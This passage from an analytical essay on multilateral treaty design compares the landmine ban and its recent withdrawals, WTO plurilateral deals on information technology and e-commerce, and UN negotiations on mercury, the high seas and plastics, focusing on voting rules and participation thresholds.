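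The final talks opened in Oslo in September, under rules that let delegates adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority if they could not all agree. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for mines in Korea, a nine-year delay for some obligations and the right to withdraw during a war. Under a consensus rule, other governments would have had to choose between these changes and no treaty. In Oslo, the United States needed the support of about 60 of the roughly 90 participants. African states made up about a third of the conference, and the Acronym Institute reported that they were united enough to deny the United States a two-thirds majority. The United States withdrew its proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty on 18 September without a vote.

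The two-thirds rule helped keep the treaty strict, as it did in the model with 31 states, because a government that wanted to soften the Austrian draft had to win over two thirds of the conference.

Members of the 1997 landmine ban promise never to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and no government can exempt itself from part of the treaty when it joins. These commitments go further than those in the 1996 protocol, especially for countries with large stocks or long borders.

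Publicity helped bring in more signatories. The Nobel Committee gave its Peace Prize to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1997, and Human Rights Watch (2011) recalls a sudden increase in support before the signing. The treaty took effect on 1 March 1999. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) quotes a Canadian parliamentary library calling this the fastest entry into force of any multilateral arms treaty, but the 1963 test ban took effect in only two months.

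Governments later reused the format to ban cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area. They finished that treaty in 2008. A parallel effort in Geneva to regulate the same weapons by consensus failed in 2011.

### What the treaty changed, and for whom

Moving this fast meant going ahead without the United States, Russia and China. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas also stayed out. Egypt and Iran still complain that governments negotiated the treaty outside the United Nations, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's annual survey. But both also cite their security needs, so negotiating at the UN would probably not have brought them in.

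The survey found large differences between members and non-members from mid-2024 to October 2025. Its figures come from a group that campaigns for the ban, though the group also reports breaches by members.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Use by government forces | Signs of use by Ukraine on an unknown scale; Thailand accuses Cambodia, which denies it | Extensive use by Russia and Myanmar; reports of use by Iran and North Korea along their borders |
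| Production | Signs of production in Ukraine | 12 countries have not ruled it out; India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be active |
| Trade | Ukraine receives American mines | The United States announces two transfers to Ukraine; Iran advertises mines for export |
| Stockpiles | 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines; Greece and Ukraine are years past their deadlines | Several countries keep large stocks |

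The UN human rights office estimates that worldwide stockpiles still contain millions of mines, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). The ban also does little to restrain armed groups, which laid mines in ten member states during the survey period.

The destroyed stocks are strong evidence that members did more than sign. The difference in use is harder to interpret, because countries that expected to need mines were less likely to join. Myanmar's army, for instance, has used them every year since the survey began in 1999, and it might well have done so even if Myanmar had joined.

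Some outsiders changed their behaviour too. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, and did not resume until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Votes for the annual General Assembly resolution backing the treaty rose from 142 in 1997 to 173 in 2024. More than a dozen countries voted for the resolution before joining the treaty, much as sequential construction would predict. But no country joined between December 2017 and March 2025, and most of the major military powers were still outside it.

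Their absence has serious consequences. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar and 1,602 for Syria. These two non-members accounted for about half of the recorded total, although many of the casualties in Syria came from explosives that people encountered when they returned home after the war.

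### Five withdrawals and a suspension

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They argued that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced similar plans two weeks later. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its surroundings.

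A withdrawal from the landmine ban takes effect six months after a government gives formal notice. The Baltic states' membership ended on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. These were the first countries to leave. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will produce mines again.

Their military case was less clear than the announcements suggested. ICBL-CMC point out that in January 2024 the Latvian armed forces advised against leaving the treaty. Their commander said that more modern weapons could achieve the same effect, and that minefields were of little use against mechanised infantry and needed constant watching. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving. In 2022 Finland's forces had described antipersonnel mines as non-essential. Governments may have learned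 something new since then, or wanted to signal resolve to Russia and reassure voters. The Finnish government did not publish the review it based its decision on.

In July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until its war with Russia ended. It argued that it had joined relying on the security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States gave it in 1994, and that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war. ICBL-CMC therefore considers the suspension unlawful, and Global Rift reports that Canada and the United Nations also reject it.

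No other country had completed a withdrawal by late November 2026. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) counts 162 members after the five departures. The UN human rights chief emphasised that one of them, Lebanon, joined in 2026 despite grave security threats of its own.

### Would the major powers have made the treaty last?

One explanation for the withdrawals is that the founders left out Russia, the state that mattered most to the five. Russia never accepted the ban and has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that this gives the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage". If Russia had joined and complied, Ukraine and its neighbours would have had less reason to object to the rules.

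A defender can have reason to want mines even if the invader has none. Finland wants the option of using mines to slow an advancing army, and it might want that option even if the Russian army had no mines. Nuclear tests are different because a test by one rival gives the other a stronger reason to test. The countries that negotiated the 1963 test ban needed each other in the treaty more than Finland needed Russia in the landmine ban.

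Also, Russia probably would not have accepted the same treaty. It did join the 1996 protocol, which lets armies keep using mines. If the Ottawa negotiators had insisted on Russia's consent, they would probably have produced a treaty similar to that protocol, and 94 countries might have had no duty to destroy their stocks. Membership also doesn't guarantee restraint, as Russia showed when it invaded Ukraine despite the assurances it gave Ukraine in 1994.

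Norway borders Russia and has remained a member, so it also goes too far to say that a direct threat would have broken any treaty. Norway hosted the Oslo negotiations and was among the first to ratify, whereas none of the five departing countries had ratified by the time the treaty took effect. Finland and Poland did so only in 2012. This comparison can't settle the matter, because there are so few cases and Norway's border with Russia is short and far north. But it suggests that a government's original willingness to join still matters decades later, and that late joiners may be the first to leave when membership becomes more of a burden.

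The major powers' absence thus limited the treaty's reach more than it caused the withdrawals. The five members probably would not have left without the threat from Russia, since no member had left before, but some threatened members stayed.

The rule against leaving during a war may have hastened the exits. A government that thinks it might need mines has to withdraw at least six months before any fighting starts, or risk being unable to leave, like Ukraine. If the founders had accepted the wartime exit that the United States wanted in Oslo, Finland might have stayed. But members could then have escaped the ban during wars, when civilians most needed its protection.

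## Trade in information technology: agreements that start at a critical mass

Supporters of the landmine ban left the forum that had blocked it and wrote their treaty elsewhere. Trade negotiators have more reason to stay in the World Trade Organization, which has a secretariat and an established procedure for settling disputes. A separate treaty would have to replace both. But the WTO decides by consensus and now has 166 members, so groups of members have tried to make deals among themselves inside the organisation. In December 1996 one group agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, chips and similar goods, and the first cuts took effect less than seven months later. Another group began negotiating rules for electronic commerce in 2019, and by late 2026 those rules had still not taken effect.

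### Sharing the benefits or keeping them

The WTO's basic rule against discrimination, most-favoured-nation treatment, requires each member to treat all the others as well as it treats any one of them. A group can cut tariffs within this rule if each participant writes the lower tariff into its schedule, the list of commitments it owes to every WTO member. The lower tariff then applies to goods from all members, including those that promised nothing in return. Participants don't need other members' permission to do this. But non-participants can free-ride on the cuts, so participants usually go ahead only when the group accounts for most of the trade in those goods.

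A group can instead limit the benefits to its participants, which makes them a club good and gives outsiders a reason to join. But this breaks the basic rule, so the group needs the consent of every WTO member, as the Hinrich Foundation explains. It has to add its agreement to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty, a list of agreements that bind only some members. Any country the deal would exclude can veto the addition.

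Supporters of newer deals hope they will follow the GATT codes, almost all of which became rules for everyone in 1995, as Hoekman and Sabel (2020) note. These supporters see an agreement among willing members as a first step towards wider participation, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026).

### Waiting for 90 percent of the trade

Governments announced the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) in Singapore on 13 December 1996, at the WTO's first ministerial conference. The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) lists 14 signatories, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Communities. Most accounts give 29 participants because they count the European countries separately. The signatories accounted for "well over 80 per cent" of world trade in the products concerned, and they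 promised to eliminate their tariffs on these products in steps by 2000.

The participants would go ahead with the cuts only if countries representing about 90 percent of the trade had accepted by 1 April 1997 and the participants were satisfied with one another's timetables. Eleven more governments, including India and Malaysia, joined in the months before that date. By the deadline, participants had approved 25 schedules covering more than 92 percent of the trade, according to *World Trade Organization* (1997), a reprint of the documents. A statement in the Oireachtas (1997), the Irish parliament, says that the first cuts followed on 1 July and that industry had driven the agreement.

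The ozone treaty already had a similar clause. The ITA's clause meant that a government with more than about a tenth of the trade could not stay out and still enjoy the others' tariff cuts, because there would be no cuts without it. Smaller traders could free-ride, but the participants could tolerate that.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose participants have a share *s* of both exports and imports, and all countries trade with one another in proportion to their size. Outsiders can then sell duty-free to participants without opening their own markets. For every dollar of those sales, participants sell *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars' worth of goods duty-free to one another. That is $4 when their share is 80 percent and $9 when it is 90 percent, and it rises quickly from there.

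| Date | Participants | Share of world trade in the products | Duty-free sales among participants per dollar of outsiders' duty-free sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 29 | Well over 80% | More than $4 |
| April 1997 | 25 schedules, one of them for the whole European Communities | More than 92% | More than $11 |
| 2008 | 70 | About 97% | About $32 |
| 2020 | 82 | About 97% | About $32 |

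The 1997 statement to the Irish parliament valued the trade covered at nearly $600 billion a year, so the outsiders' share was worth roughly $45 billion. Excluding the outsiders would have meant checking the origin of every disk drive and circuit board, in an industry that assembles products from parts made in many countries.

Free-riding was also less harmful than in the climate models, because a country that abolishes its tariff on computers gets cheaper computers even if its neighbour keeps a tariff. The country loses some revenue and bargaining power, and its own manufacturers face more competition, but its other businesses gain. This is why the ITA, unlike Nordhaus's climate club, could work without penalising outsiders.

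About a hundred WTO members had not signed in Singapore, but the agreement could take effect without any particular one of them. The negotiators required participants to account for a minimum share of the trade, rather than requiring every member's consent. This worked because they could measure each country's share, a few countries held most of the trade, and each could carry out its promise by changing its own tariff schedule. A threshold would be harder to use for an activity that governments can hide or that nobody has measured.

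### Later members and a longer list

The agreement had grown to 82 participants by 2020, according to the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement*. The dozen countries that joined after 2008 barely changed the share of trade it covered. Newcomers could join without negotiating easier terms for everyone, though the WTO notes that developing countries received extra time for some products.

The agreement's effect on trade is hard to isolate. The WTO (2012) reports that exports of IT products almost tripled in value after 1996 and reached $1.4 trillion in 2010. That was 9.5 percent of world goods trade, which implies that the total was nearly $15 trillion, up from a little over $5 trillion in 1996. The value of IT exports therefore grew little faster than that of other goods. Quantities grew much faster because prices were falling, but better chips would have lowered prices even without the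 agreement. Researchers would ideally compare the participants with similar countries that kept their tariffs, but there were few such countries because nearly all the large traders joined at the start.

Joining the ITA later changed only a country's own tariffs, because its exports already entered the participants' markets duty-free. Businesses that bought computers benefited, while local manufacturers lost protection. India's government has blamed the ITA for the decline of its domestic hardware industry and chose not to take part when others extended the agreement. This complaint helps explain why India became wary of agreements that others had designed. It doesn't show that the country as a whole lost, since cheaper computers also helped its software companies.

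The extension came in December 2015, when a smaller group abolished tariffs on another 201 products, with trade worth more than $1.3 trillion a year. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records 24 participants, while the WTO counts more than 50 because it includes each EU country separately. Reluctant ITA participants could stay out of the extension but could not stop it, and the group again extended its cuts to all WTO members. The weakness of this method was delay, as the product list went 19 years without a major update in an industry where products can become obsolete in a few.

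### Electronic commerce: a larger group with a harder subject

Rules for electronic commerce cover matters such as digital signatures, spam and the movement of data across borders. More than 70 WTO members agreed in Buenos Aires in December 2017 to start work on them, according to the digital rights group EFF, and 76 announced negotiations in January 2019. By April 2024, 90 were taking part, according to WITA's *E-Commerce Deal at the WTO Is Suddenly Back in Play*. The group included the powers that mattered most, the United States, China and the EU, but they disagreed about what the rules should achieve.

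Data caused the greatest difficulty. The United States had been the most powerful backer of proposals to guarantee that companies could move data freely across borders and to stop governments from requiring local storage. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for these proposals, and for one protecting companies' source code, because it wanted more freedom to regulate its own technology industry. The data proposals might have failed even with US support, since China restricts many data transfers and the EU restricts transfers of personal data.

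In July 2024, after five and a half years of formal talks, the group released what it called a "stabilised text". The final version, annexed to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), does not guarantee free data flows. It protects privacy laws that limit data transfers, provided those laws include some way to make transfers, and it leaves unresolved issues to later negotiations. Several other articles impose only weak obligations. For example, governments must "endeavour" to adopt a legal framework for electronic transactions, and they may not reject a contract merely because it is electronic, except where their own laws provide otherwise.

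The agreement's firmest commitment is a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions between participants, such as downloaded software. Even this ban may be reviewed after five years, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a press release from Australia's foreign ministry and its partners. The release cites research suggesting that the world forgoes about $159 billion of trade a year without the agreement. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute, calls the rules basic but insufficient.

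Governments could join the e-commerce talks without accepting any particular aim, unlike in the landmine negotiations, so much of the dilution took place inside the willing group. Support then shrank as governments came closer to committing. The Hinrich Foundation counts 82 signatories of the 2024 text. By June 2026, 73 members supported it and 67 were prepared to apply it without the WTO's approval, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*.

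### What happened in Yaoundé

Participants asked the WTO's General Council to add the e-commerce agreement to Annex 4 in February 2025 and again in December. Neither request achieved consensus. Ministers did not add it either when they met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026.

The conference also failed to renew a promise by all WTO members not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) describes this as almost the only decision of substance before the ministers. The United States had sought a permanent ban on these duties but offered to accept an extension to the end of 2030. According to the American ambassador's statements in *WTO General Council Meeting* (Barloon, 2026), 164 members supported the compromise package and two did not. After a last attempt failed in May, the United States and more than a dozen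 others announced a ban among themselves.

On 28 March, during the conference, 66 members (now 67) declared that they would apply the e-commerce agreement among themselves while still seeking to have it added to Annex 4. They account for about 70 percent of world trade. The declaration did not need the conference's approval. The United States stayed out, although, as Kanth recalls in *MC14* (2026), the first Trump administration had pressed for the talks in 2017.

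The agreement will take effect once 45 members have accepted it. Unlike the ITA's threshold, this one doesn't depend on members' share of trade. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so the EU and any 18 other members would be enough, even without China or Japan. The organisers hope to reach 45 by mid-2027, but some governments have barely started. Switzerland, for example, opened a public consultation in October 2026 that runs until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*.

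### Using the WTO without its consent

The participants had avoided the veto but still wanted the WTO's help. In their text, they named the WTO's director-general as depositary, the official who receives and records acceptances, and asked the Secretariat to service the agreement. The director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to take the role.

India and Pakistan put the matter on the General Council's agenda in July. According to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026), Pakistan had no problem with the agreement's content but objected to the use of WTO institutions without members' consent. India asked what institutional basis the arrangements had and warned that they could set a precedent. The United States, which usually favours deals among willing members, said the agreement "is not a WTO agreement".

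The EU (2026) replied that nothing in WTO law stops members from applying an agreement before it enters Annex 4, and that this one takes no rights from non-participants. In *The unravelling of the WTO's institutional sanctity*, written for the Third World Network, Mohamadieh (2026) argues that the director-general needs legal authority to act as depositary and has it only for WTO agreements. She also points out that all members pay for the staff who do the work, and that the participants could have named one of their own governments instead. Their choice of the director-general suggests how much they value the connection to the WTO. In October, the United States said that the director-general had no authority to accept the role and the EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026).

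The participants can reproduce some of what the WTO offers. Their interim annex copies the WTO's dispute procedure, but puts their own committee in charge and sends appeals to arbitration. However, they cannot exempt themselves from the WTO's rule against discrimination. The Hinrich Foundation reports that it is unclear which parts of the agreement existing WTO rules already cover. An outsider could claim the same treatment as participants under any part those rules cover.

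Even a large group needs the consent of the whole WTO membership if it wants the organisation to administer and enforce new kinds of rules. The investment facilitation agreement, which aims to simplify procedures for foreign investors, now has 131 participants, or 79 percent of the membership. Its supporters have tried twelve times to add it to the WTO's rules, and opponents have blocked it every time. At least once, India blocked it alone. The ITA's participants didn't need the whole membership's consent because they could carry out their promises through their own tariff schedules.

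India argues that deals among some members undermine a system meant for all of them, and that subjects such as investment lie outside the WTO's mandate. The first objection has some merit, because the early participants write terms that later ones may have little choice but to accept. But 94 developing economies back the investment agreement, which makes it harder for India to claim to be protecting them.

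In September 2026 India proposed principles for safeguards under which the WTO might accept such deals. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree over whether this is a real change of position. In October the African, Caribbean and Pacific group of 64 countries circulated a paper that repeated several of India's reservations, although 40 of its members take part in the investment agreement. Members would have to adopt any safeguards by consensus, so India could keep its veto over such deals by withholding its consent.

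## Mercury, the high seas and plastics: three broad negotiations compared

The WTO's deadlocks show that consensus among 166 members is hard to reach, but they don't show whether the number of members is the cause. Three United Nations environmental negotiations offer a better test. All were open to every state, and the draft rules for each allowed decisions by two thirds of the states voting if consensus failed. Governments finished treaties on mercury and the high seas, but after four years of talks they have not finished one on plastic pollution.

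| | Mercury | High seas | Plastics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | February 2009 | December 2017, after preparatory work that began in 2004 | March 2022 |
| Delegations | About 140 | Open to all 193 UN members | 183 in Geneva in 2025 |
| Sessions | Five | Five, the last in three parts, after 13 preparatory meetings | Five, the last in three parts so far |
| Decision rule | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | The same rule in draft, never adopted |
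| Result | Text agreed in January 2013 and adopted that October | Adopted in June 2023 | No agreed text; talks resume in March 2027 |
| Entry into force | August 2017 | January 2026 | – |
| Depth | Firm dates for ending many uses, loose rules for the largest sources of emissions | New power to protect ocean areas, but none over fishing or shipping bodies | Undecided; the latest draft has options to exclude limits on production |

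### Mercury: 31 months, after years of argument

Mercury damages the nervous system. It drifts across borders in the air and builds up in fish. The Minamata Convention takes its name from a Japanese city where a chemical factory discharged mercury into the bay for decades and poisoned thousands of people who ate the local fish.

Delegates first met in Stockholm in June 2010 and agreed on a text in Geneva in January 2013. The talks took about as long as those for the Kyoto Protocol. But governments had already spent much of the previous decade arguing over whether to negotiate a mercury treaty. The United States, China and India preferred voluntary partnerships. In February 2009, a month after President Obama took office, American delegates told UNEP's governing council that they now supported a binding treaty. China and India dropped their resistance, and the council agreed on a mandate the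 same week. About 140 governments then took part, but the talks could start because a few important ones had changed their positions.

The new position required little change from the United States, one of the convention's most important members. Congress had already passed a ban on mercury exports in 2008, in a bill that Obama had sponsored as a senator. In November 2013 the United States became the first country to join the convention, and it did so without a Senate vote because the government considered existing law sufficient to comply.

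The negotiations also covered only one metal, and manufacturers already had substitutes, such as digital thermometers, for most of its uses. This let negotiators set deadlines. By 2020, members had to stop making and trading a list of products that included many batteries, switches, lamps and cosmetics. Any country that needed longer could register for a five-year exemption and ask the other members for five more years, so a reluctant government could accept the common date without delaying everyone else. Negotiators also left out some uses, including vaccine preservatives and military equipment.

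The mercury negotiators were more lenient with the two largest sources of emissions, small-scale gold mining and coal burning. Countries with many small gold mines must reduce their use of mercury and eliminate it "where feasible", with no deadline. New coal plants must use the best available techniques, but for existing plants each government chooses from a list of measures and has ten years to start. China and India, which rely heavily on coal, could accept these terms.

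Funding was among the last issues settled. Developing countries wanted a dedicated fund like the one for ozone, while donors preferred the Global Environment Facility, a fund they already financed. On the final night, delegates agreed to use the Facility and add a small programme for training and technical help.

Members have since made the mercury treaty stricter, as the ozone treaty's members did with theirs. In 2023 they agreed to end the manufacture and trade of the remaining fluorescent lamps by 2027. In 2025 they agreed to phase out mercury dental fillings by 2034, whereas the original text had only asked countries to reduce them.

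### The high seas: nearly two decades

The high seas, the waters outside any country's jurisdiction, make up almost two thirds of the ocean. The UN General Assembly set up a working group on high-seas wildlife in 2004. It met nine times between 2006 and 2015 and made little progress for the first five years.

European governments wanted to create protected areas. Developing countries cared more about genetic material from marine organisms, which companies can use in medicines and other products. They wanted a share of the profits, arguing that the deep ocean belongs to all humanity. The United States, Japan and Russia were wary of new rules and defended the existing freedom to use the high seas. In 2011 the Europeans and the developing countries agreed to treat their demands as one package, along with environmental impact assessments and help for poorer countries. Neither side could then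 get what it wanted without supporting the other.

The General Assembly decided in 2015 to develop a treaty. A preparatory committee met four times, and the formal conference opened in September 2018. The pandemic interrupted it for two and a half years. Delegates agreed on a text in March 2023, after a last session that ran for more than 36 hours, and adopted it on 19 June.

Much of the high seas treaty's content comes from the package of issues that countries negotiated together. If members cannot reach consensus on creating a protected area, they can create it by a three-quarters vote, though a member that objects on certain grounds within 120 days can opt out. Developed members pay into a fund for sharing the benefits of genetic resources, without having to prove which product came from which organism. Each country assesses the environmental impact of its own activities and decides whether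 they go ahead.

Even this long process did not resolve the hardest conflicts. The treaty gives its members no authority over the organisations that already regulate fishing, shipping and seabed mining, so members cannot close an area to fishing by themselves. The treaty took effect on 17 January 2026, 120 days after the sixtieth ratification. By then the United States had signed but not ratified it, and Russia had not signed.

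The General Assembly wrote the two-thirds fallback into the conference's mandate in 2017, before the bargaining began. Delegates never used it. *Obstructionist Tactics in Decision Making* (2024), a brief by the environmental group Trash Hero, reports that one country had reservations about the treaty at its adoption but decided not to call for a vote, out of deference to developing countries. That country was Russia, which formally distanced itself from the decision. Deference may well have been a motive, but Russia would also have lost the vote. In the climate talks, which have no such fallback, the same objection might have blocked the text.

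The option of falling back on a vote doesn't fully explain the pace, because the conference had it from the start and still needed nearly five years. The threat of a vote was most useful at the end, when almost everyone supported the text and one large country did not.

### Plastics: a dispute about production

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body, called for a binding treaty on plastic pollution that would address "the full life cycle of plastic". Governments planned five sessions and hoped to finish by the end of 2024.

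They have disagreed since about whether the life cycle includes production. Supporters of production limits argue that waste collection cannot keep up with growing output. In the most specific proposal, Rwanda and Peru suggested cutting the production of primary polymers, the raw material of plastic goods, by 40 percent by 2040. IDDRI, a French policy institute, reported after the fourth session that the most ambitious options had been blocked because the committee had no rules for adopting proposals by majority vote.

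Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran, Kuwait and other producers reply that the mandate covers pollution, not production. Almost all new plastic comes from oil and gas, so a limit on it would reduce demand for what they sell. In informal discussions, some delegates admitted that their definition of the life cycle was legal and political rather than scientific, and cited each country's right to exploit its own resources, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025). Nigeria also rejected global caps, and many developing countries, not only oil exporters, worry about jobs in plastics manufacturing and the cost of substitutes.

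The United States has also changed sides on plastics, with the opposite effect to its change on mercury. Bryce's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* describes how the country had begun to retreat from its support for production cuts by late 2024, and under President Trump it joined the oil producers in opposing them.

### The voting rule that nobody adopted

The plastics committee provisionally adopted the rules of the mercury talks, according to Down To Earth's *Slow progress on treaty to end global plastic pollution*. Rule 38.1 allowed a two-thirds vote "as a last resort". At the second session, in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia objected, with support from Iran, India, Brazil and China, and said it would not move forward until the rule was bracketed as disputed. Delegates spent two of their five days on the dispute. They settled on a statement that members had "different views"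 on the rule and that even its provisional use was in dispute (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 31 May 2023*, 2023).

This left open whether anyone could call a vote. At the next attempt to finish the treaty, in Busan, South Korea, in late 2024, India, Russia and the Arab states insisted that delegates not invoke the rule, and the meeting agreed to proceed on that basis, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25 November* (2024). The countries that wanted a strong treaty thus gave up the threat of a vote at that session.

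### From Busan to Geneva

In Busan, Rwanda spoke for 85 countries that wanted limits on plastic production, and Mexico for 95 that wanted lists of harmful chemicals. On finance, 110 developing countries backed an African proposal. Their opponents replied that their own side represented half the world's population. The session ended with a 22-page draft from the chair, Luis Vayas of Ecuador, compared with the 68 pages that delegates had brought from earlier sessions. Countries had still not agreed on production, chemicals or finance.

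Delegates met again in Geneva in August 2025. They worked in four large groups for more than a week, and the text grew so much that one of the group chairs called it a "Christmas tree". With two days left, Vayas replaced it with his own draft, which left out production. Dozens of delegations protested, including the EU, Kenya and the small island states. India and China thought the draft was good enough to work from.

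On the last full day of the plastics talks in Geneva, a group of 15 countries led by Chile and Japan tried to settle production, finance, plastic products and decision-making as a package. One delegate said this was the first time they had really had "constructive conversations". But Japan complained that the chair's next draft, circulated at 12:48 a.m., did not adequately reflect the group's work, and Iran that the process had excluded many countries. The meeting closed a few hours later without a treaty. As in Copenhagen in 2009, a small group made progress that the full conference did not accept, though the Geneva group had only a day and never produced its own text.

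Dauvergne and Allan (2025), in *UN politics won't deliver an ambitious plastics treaty*, consider the failure a partial success, because most governments refused to accept a weak treaty just to have one. As in Antalya, supporters of a strong text were prepared to block a weak one.

### A vote on the chair, but not on the treaty

Vayas resigned as chair in October 2025. The only formal session of 2026 lasted one day, 7 February, and dealt only with elections. Saudi Arabia wanted to choose the new chair by consensus. After two pauses for consultation failed, delegates elected Julio Cordano of Chile by secret ballot, with 92 votes to 53 for Senegal's candidate. Argentina asked the others not to treat this as a precedent, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 7 February 2026* (2026). The committee had also elected officers by vote in Paris, so it can evidently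 vote, but delegates still dispute whether it can vote on matters of substance.

Cordano has since met the heads of delegation informally. Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* reports that some supporters of a strong agreement feel excluded. He then released an "aid to negotiations", a draft with options for each article. Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* quotes the draft's new clause on scope, under which the treaty would not apply to "[levels of] production" of plastic polymers. The brackets let delegates choose between excluding production altogether and excluding only limits on how much countries produce.

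Environmental groups say that this gives the oil producers what they want and ignores about 100 countries that want caps. Cordano told the Associated Press that everybody has to be able to accept the treaty in the end (KSL, *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*). If he is right, the producers' position largely determines how much the treaty can require. Negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

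### Would a vote have produced a treaty?

David Azoulay, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Bryce that a vote would have brought an agreement "very, very much closer". He thinks the possibility of a vote is enough to give every government a reason to negotiate, because none wants to be on the losing side. Alexandra Harrington, who chairs a plastics task force at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, says an early vote would have shown which countries wanted a treaty. Those countries might then have avoided weakening the text for governments that would never ratify it. She points out that any country could still call for a vote under rule 38.1.

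Such a vote would probably start with a dispute over whether it was legal, because the producers maintain that the committee never adopted the rule. WWF's *In crisis lies opportunities* therefore recommends adopting clear rules of procedure first.

The majority that wants production limits might also be too small to win a vote. If all 183 countries in Geneva had voted, a proposal would have needed 122 votes for a two-thirds majority. The 85 countries that Rwanda spoke for are 37 short of that, and the 100 or so that now want limits are about 22 short. Abstentions don't count as votes, so with 100 countries in favour, production limits would pass if no more than 50 voted against them. The most popular proposal in Geneva, from 120 countries, was to allow two-thirds votes at the meetings of the future treaty's members. It would have fallen two votes short if every other country had opposed it.

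Voting might still have helped by changing which deals were worth making. Supporters of production limits could have offered more money to developing countries that cared mainly about finance, much as the Europeans and developing countries combined their demands in the high seas negotiations. Such a deal would have needed the support of about 20 more governments under a two-thirds rule, whereas consensus would also have required Saudi Arabia's agreement, which money was unlikely to secure.

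Countries that lose a vote can also refuse to join the treaty. Fernando Tormos-Aponte of the Just Transition Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, expects that the United States would stay out of an ambitious treaty. The US State Department made a similar argument to Mongabay (*UN Paris meeting presses ahead with binding plastics treaty*, 2023), saying that prescriptive rules would leave many countries outside and so fail to raise ambition overall.

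### Writing the treaty somewhere else

Dauvergne and Allan want willing states to start again outside the UN, beginning with a small, invitation-only meeting. They note that the Antarctic Treaty grew from 12 signatories to 58 parties, and that the UN can provide administrative support for treaties negotiated elsewhere. *Back to Basics* (2026), a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, lists negotiating outside the UN as one of three fallback options, with the landmine ban as the model. The other two are to ask the General Assembly to restore a workable decision rule and to add a plastics protocol to the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste.

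Some negotiators told Bryce that leaving would damage an already weak UN system. *Breaking the Deadlock* (Boljkovac, 2025) reports the counterargument that another route could be at least as legitimate, because the present talks arguably don't respect the mandate governments gave them. Switzerland's lead negotiator, Felix Wertli, gave Bryce the more practical objection that too few governments want to leave. He suggested the Basel Convention, whose members can vote. The United States is not a member, so it could not vote there. But the convention deals with waste, and governments that reject production limits under a mandate covering the full life cycle would have an even stronger case against such limits there.

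A coalition's main difficulty would be that, unlike the founders of the ozone treaty, it probably wouldn't control the market. China is the largest producer of plastic, and the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose limits. If a coalition capped its own production but kept importing freely, factories elsewhere could produce more to replace it. Rules on products and chemicals would work better, because a large group of consuming countries can refuse imports that don't meet its standards, wherever they were made. Some of the experts Bryce consulted expect a treaty among the major consumers to change markets this way, while others think it would need China.

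### Why two finished and one has not

The three negotiations had similar numbers of participants, so size alone cannot explain the difference between them. But size may explain some of the delay, since the high seas conference was slow even though it could fall back on a vote and no single country could stop it.

Conflicting interests among major producers explain more of the difference. No large economy depended on selling mercury, and the countries that burned the most coal got rules they could accept. In the high seas talks, governments were arguing partly about profits nobody had yet earned, and they left existing fishing bodies in charge. In the plastics talks, some of the most powerful participants would lose sales if the treaty did what its supporters most want.

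A broad scope does not by itself prevent agreement. The mercury treaty also covers a full life cycle and limits production, since members may not open new mercury mines and must close existing ones within 15 years. Few governments had much to lose from those limits. Plastic is in thousands of products and has many more producers, so almost every article of a plastics treaty affects an industry that some government wants to protect. Negotiators could shorten the talks by dropping limits on production, as the nuclear powers did when they left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban. However, the EU says it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste, so a narrower scope would satisfy the producers but might lose the treaty's strongest supporters.

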